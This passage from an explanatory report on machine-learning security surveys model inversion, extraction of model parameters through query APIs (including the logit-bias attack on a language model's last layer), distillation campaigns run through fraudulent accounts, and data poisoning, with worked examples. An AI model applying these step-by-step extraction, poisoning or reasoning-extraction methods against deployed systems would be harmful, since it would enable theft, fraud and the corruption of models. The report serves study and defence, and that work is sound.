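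These percentages come from the kind of judge that Ho and colleagues criticized, so they probably overstate how many faces a person would recognize. But a separate face-comparison network also placed the new reconstructions closer to the real photographs. The defenses had made the information harder to extract with one attack but had not removed it.

Smith and colleagues also scored the original reconstructions with a different classifier, which they had trained to resist adversarial examples. This training should make it rely more on visible features. For the undefended model, a ResNet-152, the attack's measured success rate fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. This supports Ho and colleagues, who saw a larger drop with the same attack and type of model. But for one model that had also been trained to resist adversarial examples, the rate rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. So no single classifier's score reliably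 measures how much a model reveals.

Even when an attack reconstructs the correct face, the result is usually a general likeness of the person rather than a particular training photograph. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, scored reconstructions against individual training images and found that even the most advanced attack failed to recover many of them. This matters less for face recognition, where a good likeness is enough to identify someone. In a hospital's diagnostic model, each class is a disease shared by many patients, so a reconstruction typical of the class need not resemble any of them.

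### Reconstructing records from shared gradients

In federated learning, several hospitals can train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital calculates how its own records would change the model's parameters and sends only these changes, called gradients, to a central server. A dishonest server operator can use the gradients to reconstruct the records.

In the simplest case, the model's first layer multiplies a patient's age by a weight and adds a constant. If the hospital calculates a gradient from one record, the gradient for the weight equals the gradient for the constant times the patient's age. A server that receives gradients of 6.2 for the weight and 0.1 for the constant can divide the first by the second to find that the patient is 62.

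A gradient from a batch of records mixes them together, so the attacker has to search for inputs that would produce it. *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual method. The attacker makes up random records, calculates their gradients, and adjusts the records to reduce

mismatch = ‖gradient from the made-up records − gradient received‖²

As the mismatch shrinks, the made-up records can come to resemble the real ones. The population objection doesn't apply, because the gradient comes from particular patients' records. But the attacker has to see the updates sent during training, so access to the finished model's outputs isn't enough.

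### Surveys and competing definitions

Dibbo's *SoK: Model Inversion Attack Landscape* (2023) was an early systematic review of these attacks. It uses "model inversion" to mean either inferring a sensitive attribute of a training record or reconstructing the record itself, whether image, recording or text. It also classifies the attacks along other dimensions and reviews defenses. Dibbo considered the subject underexplored and the attacks' characteristics inconsistent. The review drew mainly on early work with tables and images, and it predates the recent findings about unreliable judges.

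Researchers still disagree about what "model inversion" means. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey of more than 200 works, notes that some papers use the term for attribute inference. NIST's taxonomy reserves it for reconstructing a representative of a class, which would exclude the original warfarin attack. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found no consensus on how to define data reconstruction or measure its quality, and proposed definitions for attacks on image models.

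## Recovering a model's parameters through its query interface

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. An attacker can use the copy to avoid paying for more queries or to find ways around a spam or fraud filter. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted models from two commercial services with at most a few thousand queries each, and needed only school algebra for the simplest models.

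### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a common classifier for problems with two classes. It multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability *p*. The conversion is reversible, using the same rescaling that the likelihood ratio attack applies to confidence scores:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + bias

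Each probability that the service returns therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, as long as none of the equations can be derived from the others. Suppose a model has two features and the attacker sends three queries:

| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 |
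| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 |

In the first query both features are zero, so the bias is −1. The second gives *w*₁ − 1 = 1, so *w*₁ is 2. The third gives *w*₂ − 1 = −2, so *w*₂ is −1. The attacker can now calculate the model's output for any query.

Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries, and at most 113, to copy models of this type, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, such an attack would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

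Querying a neural network gives equations that cannot be solved exactly by algebra, but an attacker can solve them approximately, much as a developer trains a model. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test records.

### Tracing the branches of a decision tree

The tests in a decision tree lead each record to an endpoint, called a leaf, which has a class and a confidence score. The score doesn't change smoothly with the input, so there are no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the class and score together as a label for the leaf.

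Suppose a hospital's decision tree rates a 50-year-old smoker "high risk" with a confidence of 0.83. The attacker keeps everything else fixed and tries ages 0 and 100, which return different scores. The attacker then repeatedly halves the interval and finds that the score changes at ages 40 and 60, so this leaf covers smokers between those ages. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" returns a new score, which reveals another leaf. The attacker explores that leaf in the same way and continues until no new leaves turn up.

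The method can miss a branch if two leaves share the same class and score. One of the trees, built from a survey about steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct labels, and the copy matched it on 92% of test records. BigML, which hosted the trees, also accepted queries with missing features. If a query lacked the feature tested at some point in the tree, BigML returned the answer for that point. The attacker could therefore start with an empty query at the top of the tree and work down one test at a time. This produced a copy of the steak tree that matched on every record.

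The researchers tested their attacks on BigML and Amazon using models they had trained themselves. All four copies in the table agreed with the originals on 100% of the inputs tested:

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
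| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. For the income model, Amazon's service sorted numbers such as age into ranges before applying the weights, but didn't reveal the ranges' boundaries. The attackers found them by watching for jumps in the output.

### Accurate copies and faithful copies

Suppose a hospital's classifier mistakes a rare form of pneumonia for bronchitis. A competitor copying the classifier to sell its own product would rather the copy got this case right. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier needs a copy that makes the same mistake. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call the competitor's goal accuracy and the attacker's goal fidelity. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, in which the copy gives the same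 output as the original for every possible input.

An attacker can make an accurate copy of a model with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues tested an attacker who had the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels and could query a classifier that was 95.75% accurate. The attacker asked the classifier to label some of the images, then trained a copy using a method that also learns from unlabeled images. The copy was 88.0% accurate with 250 queries and 93.3% accurate with 4,000.

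Fidelity is harder to achieve by training. The researchers repeatedly trained a classifier on the same pictures of clothing, with the same starting parameters and order of examples, so the runs differed only because of small irregularities in how graphics chips carry out calculations. The resulting models still agreed on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of images made of random pixels. An attacker who trains a copy can't control the random events in the original's training, so some of the copy's answers will differ from the original's.

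An attacker can instead try to recover the parameters directly, but this can't work for every network. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small networks return zero for almost every input, and an attacker has to find the rare exceptions by trial and error. With pixels that take 256 values, such a network with only 15 hidden neurons could require about 256⁵ queries, or a trillion. Practical attacks assume that the target isn't built this way.

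### Finding where the output bends

In many neural networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule, called ReLU, makes the network's output a combination of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend is where some neuron switches on or off.

Suppose one neuron computes max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1) and the network multiplies the result by 3. If the attacker holds *x*₂ at zero and raises *x*₁, the output bends at *x*₁ = 0.5, where the neuron switches on. Across the bend, the output's slope changes by 6 in the *x*₁ direction and by −3 in the *x*₂ direction. These changes have the same ratio as the neuron's weights, 2 to −1. The weighted inputs plus the bias must equal zero at the bend, so the bias is −1 on the same scale.

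The attacker can't learn the neuron's scale, because doubling everything that goes into it and halving its effect on the next layer would leave the output unchanged. For the same reason, the copy doesn't need the original scale to give the same answers. The attacker does have to find out which side of the bend is active, because the change in slope is the same either way.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how to recover a model from a service that explains each answer by giving the slope of the output with respect to each input feature. One such explanation reveals every weight of a linear model. For a network with one hidden layer of *h* neurons, the number of queries needed grows roughly as *h* log *h*, regardless of how many features the input has.

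Jagielski and colleagues made the attack work without explanations from the model, by estimating the slopes from small differences in the output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended it to deeper networks. Once attackers know the first layer, they can calculate what it sends to the second, so they can recover the network one layer at a time. The researchers compared this to recovering a cipher's key by encrypting chosen messages. Neural networks are not designed to resist such attacks, unlike ciphers, which cryptographers spent decades learning to protect.

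"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" (2020) describes an attack that copied a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000004. This network had only one hidden layer. The deepest network the paper reports extracting had three hidden layers and just 1,110 parameters. The attacker had to know the network's layout, be able to submit any input, and see complete outputs calculated with 64-bit precision.

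### Deeper networks and label-only attacks

The 2020 attack had to search through combinations to find the active side of each bend in a deep network, and the number of combinations doubles with every added neuron. Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need for this search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). In one of their tests, the attacker adjusts the input so that only one neuron's sum changes. If the output stays the same, the neuron is inactive at that point. With such tests, their attack's running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of exponentially.

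These attacks still needed numerical outputs. A service that returns only a label, such as "pneumonia", hides the bends in the output, so *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) used inputs on the boundary between two labels instead. Its attack took exponential time and applied only to limited models. In 2025, Carlini and other researchers found that this boundary also bends wherever a neuron switches, and used those bends to reduce the running time to polynomial.

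Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that this speed depends on an assumption that fails in deep networks. Some neurons are almost always active, so the attacker finds no bend from them. The attacker can't leave them out, because they affect the next layer's inputs. The number of queries needed to find an input that switches such a neuron off grows exponentially with the network's depth. Ito and colleagues instead infer the neuron's effect from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy gives the right answers as long as the neuron is active, which it nearly always is.

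Work from late 2026 shows that these methods are still far from working on commercial models. Many models calculate with 16-bit numbers, which blur the tiny differences that the attacks measure. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, reduced the error by combining all of a network's outputs instead of using one, but the gain was clearest at 32 bits. The November 2026 paper *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which studies extraction from power measurements, concluded that the polynomial-time query attacks could not be applied to its larger 16-bit image models.

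Deep layers remain hard to extract even with privileged access to a network's internal values and parameters. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, had such access but recovered no neurons from the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network. They recovered 51 to 57 when they replaced ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers another variant, which has adjustable slopes.

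### The last layer of a language model

Large language models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make a tiny change to a query and measure the effect. They are also far bigger than any network in these experiments and contain components the attacks can't handle. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided these difficulties by starting from the output.

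Just before its last layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, typically a few thousand. The last layer converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 tokens. Because all these scores are computed from only a few thousand numbers, only some combinations of scores can occur.

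Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its last layer multiplies the first hidden number by (1, 0, 1, 2), multiplies the second by (0, 1, 1, −1), and adds the results:

| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Scores the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The third set of scores is the sum of the first two. Every further set will also be a combination of the first two, because the model computes all its scores from two hidden numbers. An attacker who sees only the scores can therefore conclude that the width is 2. With a real model, the attacker collects scores for more and more prompts until each new set is a combination of earlier ones, apart from rounding errors. For the version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, this happened at 2,048 prompts, which matches its true width of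 2,048.

The same scores reveal the last layer, up to one ambiguity. In the example, (3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0) span the same set of possible scores as the model's own two lists. Other pairs do too, and the attacker can't tell from the outputs alone which pair the model uses.

Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The attackers added a large bias to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five, next to the token that was originally most likely. They could then calculate

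score of token − score of top token = log-probability of token − log-probability of top token − bias

If a token with a bias of 50 has a log-probability of 0 and the top token has −38, the biased token's true score is 12 below the top token's. Repeating this for other tokens recovers the rest of the scores.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five of its models that were available in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct:

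| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers did not extract the last three layers, to protect the weights, and they deleted the data they had collected. Knowing the width helps a competitor estimate a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret for its newer models. But the last layer is a small part of a language model and can't answer a prompt by itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it.

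OpenAI and Google both changed their services after the researchers warned them, blocking the attack or making it more expensive. Another team had independently discovered the same weakness.

### Defenses

The most obvious defense is to return less information. Tramèr and colleagues tested attacks on services that return only labels, without confidence scores. Copying a two-class linear model then took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as with the scores. An attacker willing to accept a 99% match needed 827. For the more complex models, label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding the scores makes theft more expensive, but a few thousand queries cost very little at 2016 prices.

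Rounding the scores hides the small differences that reveal a bend. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Noman and other researchers tested this defense and then defeated it by measuring slopes over longer distances, so that the output changed by more than the rounding.

Language model services could stop the published attack on the last layer by removing the logit bias, but customers use it to control what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would keep some of its uses. Banning customers from using the bias and log-probabilities in the same query would raise the attack's cost only about tenfold, from $1 to $10 for ada's width. The researchers also showed that a developer can disguise the width by adding small random components to the last layer. They made a version of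 GPT-2 with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

A developer can also try to train a network that is hard to copy. TraintoDefend, a method published in 2025, pushes neurons toward similar weights so that they switch at the same points and an attacker can't separate their effects. Its designers reported that existing attacks did not succeed within 48 hours. Researchers had believed this was the only effective defense against this type of attack, but Wu and colleagues found that neurons with similar weights often still switch separately, and that the older attack was failing for a different reason. The attack grouped measurements as coming from the same neuron if enough of the weights matched, so it could confuse (2, −1, 4, 3) with (2, −1, 4, −5). When Wu and colleagues changed the rule to compare all the weights, the attack's recovery of the protected layer's weights and biases,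 up to scale and sign, rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks they tested. These networks were small, but so were the ones that older attacks could copy.

A service can try to detect extraction, rather than prevent it, by looking for suspicious patterns of queries. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on their simplest models is difficult to detect this way because it takes only 41 queries, which need not follow any pattern. The last-layer attack takes millions, but an attacker can spread them over many accounts, so the service would have to monitor all its customers' queries together, which would somewhat reduce their privacy. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues note that attackers have often evaded published detectors.

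Watermarking helps an owner recognize a stolen copy of a model. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. A copy that behaves exactly like the original would include the watermark, but one trained on the model's answers to other inputs might not. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out that detection methods such as this can't protect a model on their own. They also found that attackers can fool many published defenses, and that others work only under specific conditions.

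### What the surveys include

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on attacks and defenses, going back to 2005. They define model stealing as obtaining a model's parameters, its architecture, the settings used to train it, or an approximation of its behavior. They include system-level attacks that measure a computer's power use or timing, but leave out papers that use extraction only as a step toward another attack. They classify attacks by goal, method and type of target model, and compare how well the attacks perform and which defenses fail against them. In most of the attacks, the attacker trains a substitute on the target's answers, which is the approach behind the distillation campaigns in the next section.

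Zhao, Li and colleagues published two surveys in 2025 that are broader in different ways. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* classifies the work by attack mechanism, defense and computing environment (such as the cloud, phones and other local devices, or federated learning), and also discusses legal and social consequences. Some of its evidence for real-world harm is weak. For example, it cites a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates, but imitating someone's voice doesn't require a stolen model.

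The team's other survey, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), defines model extraction much more broadly. Besides copying a model's behavior or parameters, it counts extracting training data and stealing prompts, such as the hidden instructions a company writes for its chatbot. Zhao and colleagues include training data on the grounds that it is the source of what the model has learned. Their definition covers the attack that recovered people's contact details from GPT-2 without copying the model, an attack that Oliynyk and colleagues would exclude.

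The wider definition also makes defenses harder to compare, because a method that stops a model from revealing patient letters may not prevent a competitor from copying its behavior. The survey's treatment of the last-layer attack is also misleading, because it lists the attack under copying a model's general functionality and concludes that commercial systems with billions of parameters are vulnerable, although the attack recovered only one layer. Elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that recovering all the parameters of a model that size remains impractical.

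## Distillation campaigns against commercial language models

A company can use distillation to acquire a rival model's abilities without recovering its parameters. It trains its own model (the student) on answers collected from the rival's model (the teacher). Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026, US companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of using fake accounts to distill American models on an industrial scale, in violation of the companies' terms of use.

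### What a student learns from a teacher

A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes a small published example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. This training uses the usual language-model loss, but the student model predicts text written by the teacher model.

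*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers use stronger models as teachers to invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade a student model's work, as well as to supply answers. The grades are useful in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) measured how much distillation helps small models learn mathematics. They trained some student models on a teacher model's worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning on the same questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The students trained both ways had at most 3 billion parameters,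 so the gain may differ for the largest models.

They explain the result by looking at many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 6% chance of producing at least one correct solution for reinforcement learning to reward. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 96%. The distillation loss heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student picks up a wide range of the teacher's methods, along with some mistakes. Reinforcement learning then favors the methods that work.

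Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the student's developer still needs advanced chips. Distillation may also leave out the teacher's safety training. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a model distilled for coding can keep strong coding skills while learning little about which requests to refuse.

### The accusations

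On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese companies:

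| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It matched some of the Moonshot metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at the company. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

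Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer.

In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign actors of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "critical core" of their model development. They also alleged that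 Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. DW reported in July that Kimi K3 rivals Fable 5 on key benchmarks.

On September 30, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, which the models produce before answering and OpenAI hides from users. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators extracted the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. The earliest activity OpenAI observed dates from the first week of July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, so this campaign is unlikely to explain much of K3's performance.

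### What outsiders can check

Chinese researchers' publications confirm that they train models on American models' output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* covers similar evidence from military research, including an analysis of more than 60 papers.

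These documents don't show who was behind the fake accounts, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the accusers. Anthropic published totals, a description of its methods and an approximation of one prompt, but not the records that tie the accounts to the companies. OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic used its report to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

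The agencies' advisory alleges that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later updated both R1 and V3, but the updates don't explain how it could have used GPT-5 by mid-2025. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released under a permissive license, so using that model is not evidence of wrongdoing.

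### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these indicate the companies' effort rather than how much their models improved. CNAS tries to gauge the improvement more directly by comparing token counts. It cites one estimate that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and another that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion to fine-tune R1. It concludes that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed the amount used for R1 by orders of magnitude.

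A third would be 8 to 21 times as large, but the companies didn't take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, so the comparison is much more striking for MiniMax. These figures cover only the traffic Anthropic detected.

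A direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce this pattern, but so might a decision to spend limited resources on commercially useful skills.

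CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not keep paying for distillation if it didn't work. That is a good reason to believe it helps, and Javaheri and colleagues' experiments also suggest that it does. Neither shows that distillation accounts for most of the progress.

### Is it legitimate?

Distillation is not itself illegal, and even its critics use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, so the campaigns most clearly breach those companies' terms of service. Fake accounts may be more serious, as CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials could amount to wire fraud or unauthorized computer access under US law.

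When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the accusations as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned in September of countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

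American companies also benefit from Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. This differs from the alleged distillation campaigns because the Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

### Defenses and their cost to honest users

Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, the routes that distillers most often exploited. Honest students and small companies now have to go through the same checks. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI closes whole networks of linked accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week. CNAS found a reseller that lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses. Account checks also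 can't stop a developer from buying conversations that other people have had with a model, which Martindale describes as hard to block.

Classifiers can instead look for suspicious traffic, such as tens of thousands of variations on an innocent-looking request for a careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that people also use every common distillation technique for harmless purposes. A company testing its own software, for example, may send thousands of similar prompts. Wider monitoring would also reduce privacy. Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it won't share their prompts or the answers with Claude's developer, Anthropic, which therefore may not see a campaign that runs there. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described a general trade-off between preventing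 misuse and making products easy to use.

Developers also withhold their models' full reasoning and show users a summary. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting the exact reasoning. The company trained copies of one student model on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or the summaries and answers that users see, and the copies trained on the exact reasoning did better on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI also reported that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in an internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

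Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the reasoning protects less than these figures imply. They used a weak model to reconstruct approximate reasoning from summaries and answers, then trained a student on it. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well as one trained on the full reasoning. The approach also worked with summaries from commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI's students learned directly from the summaries and on a different subject. But an attacker who can reconstruct useful reasoning doesn't need to extract the original, and the 0.2% figure doesn't measure that risk.

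Hiding reasoning traces also hurts honest users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Without them, a faulty agent may run longer before anyone stops it.

The most intrusive defense is to alter the answers. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the responses to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing it. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which changes a teacher model's output in ways that harm student models trained on it. At its three settings, it cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The two weaker settings initially harmed the student, but after reinforcement learning it performed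 almost as well as a student trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but no company could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of altering the reasoning without the attacker noticing.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This estimate can't include campaigns the company fails to recognize. A 90% cut to the 16 million exchanges reported in February would still leave 1.6 million, more than ten times DeepSeek's share of the February total.

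### Is distillation a form of model extraction?

A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April calls these campaigns "model extraction attacks". They fit Oliynyk and colleagues' definition of model stealing, which includes approximating a model's behavior. The attacker uses only the model's inputs and outputs, but wants certain capabilities, not its parameters or a faithful copy.

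Some of the alleged activity involves no copying of answers. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a grader, and Claude's scores could guide the training of a model that wrote its own answers. Success is also harder to judge in distillation than in parameter recovery. Researchers who recover a small network's parameters can compare the copy with the original, but a student model that has had further training may solve more problems while agreeing with its teacher less often.

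Permission matters more in distillation than in the older attacks. A customer with the developer's consent could send the same prompts and train on the same answers, and OpenAI sells tools for doing this with its own models. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as systematic use of a model's output without authorization. CNAS's definition covers only models developed for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American startup that used thousands of fake accounts to distill Claude for itself would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

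## Data poisoning and backdoors

The attacks described so far copy a model or extract information from it. Data poisoning instead changes what the model learns.

A detector that protects a computer network might flag any measurement more than 10 away from the average of its past data. If it has 99 measurements that average 0, an attacker can plant one at 10, the highest value the detector accepts, which moves the average to 0.1. The next planted measurement can be 10.1, which moves the average to about 0.2. If no genuine data arrives in the meantime, 23 planted measurements push the average past 2, and the detector accepts a measurement of 12 that it would have flagged at the start.

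Papernot and colleagues describe an attack of this kind in which Kloft and other researchers calculated which planted points would move the average furthest. Systems that keep retraining on new data are especially exposed, because the attacker can keep adding to it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with users and picked up offensive statements from them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, lists Tay among several real cases.

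### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li worked out a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. To guarantee an error rate of at most ε, whatever the attacker does, the training data must satisfy

corrupted share ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, the corrupted share can be at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

Suppose one in ten of a hospital's patients has a set of symptoms that always indicates sarcoidosis. Among 1,000 genuine records, 100 show these symptoms. An attacker adds 100 records with the same symptoms and the diagnosis "bronchitis", which make up 9% of the new total of 1,100. The training data now contains equal numbers of both diagnoses for these symptoms, and the learning algorithm has no way to distinguish the genuine records from the fake ones. If the resulting model predicts bronchitis, it will be wrong about 10% of patients. Collecting more records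 doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

The limit describes the best that any algorithm could do, and real algorithms may do much worse. It also concerns the average error over all patients, so it doesn't rule out an attack that uses far less data to harm only a few of them.

### Finding the most harmful record

The simplest attack on a classifier is to flip training labels at random. Papernot and colleagues report that attackers had to flip about 40% of the labels this way to degrade a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. When attackers instead chose examples that the model classified with confidence, they had to flip about 30%.

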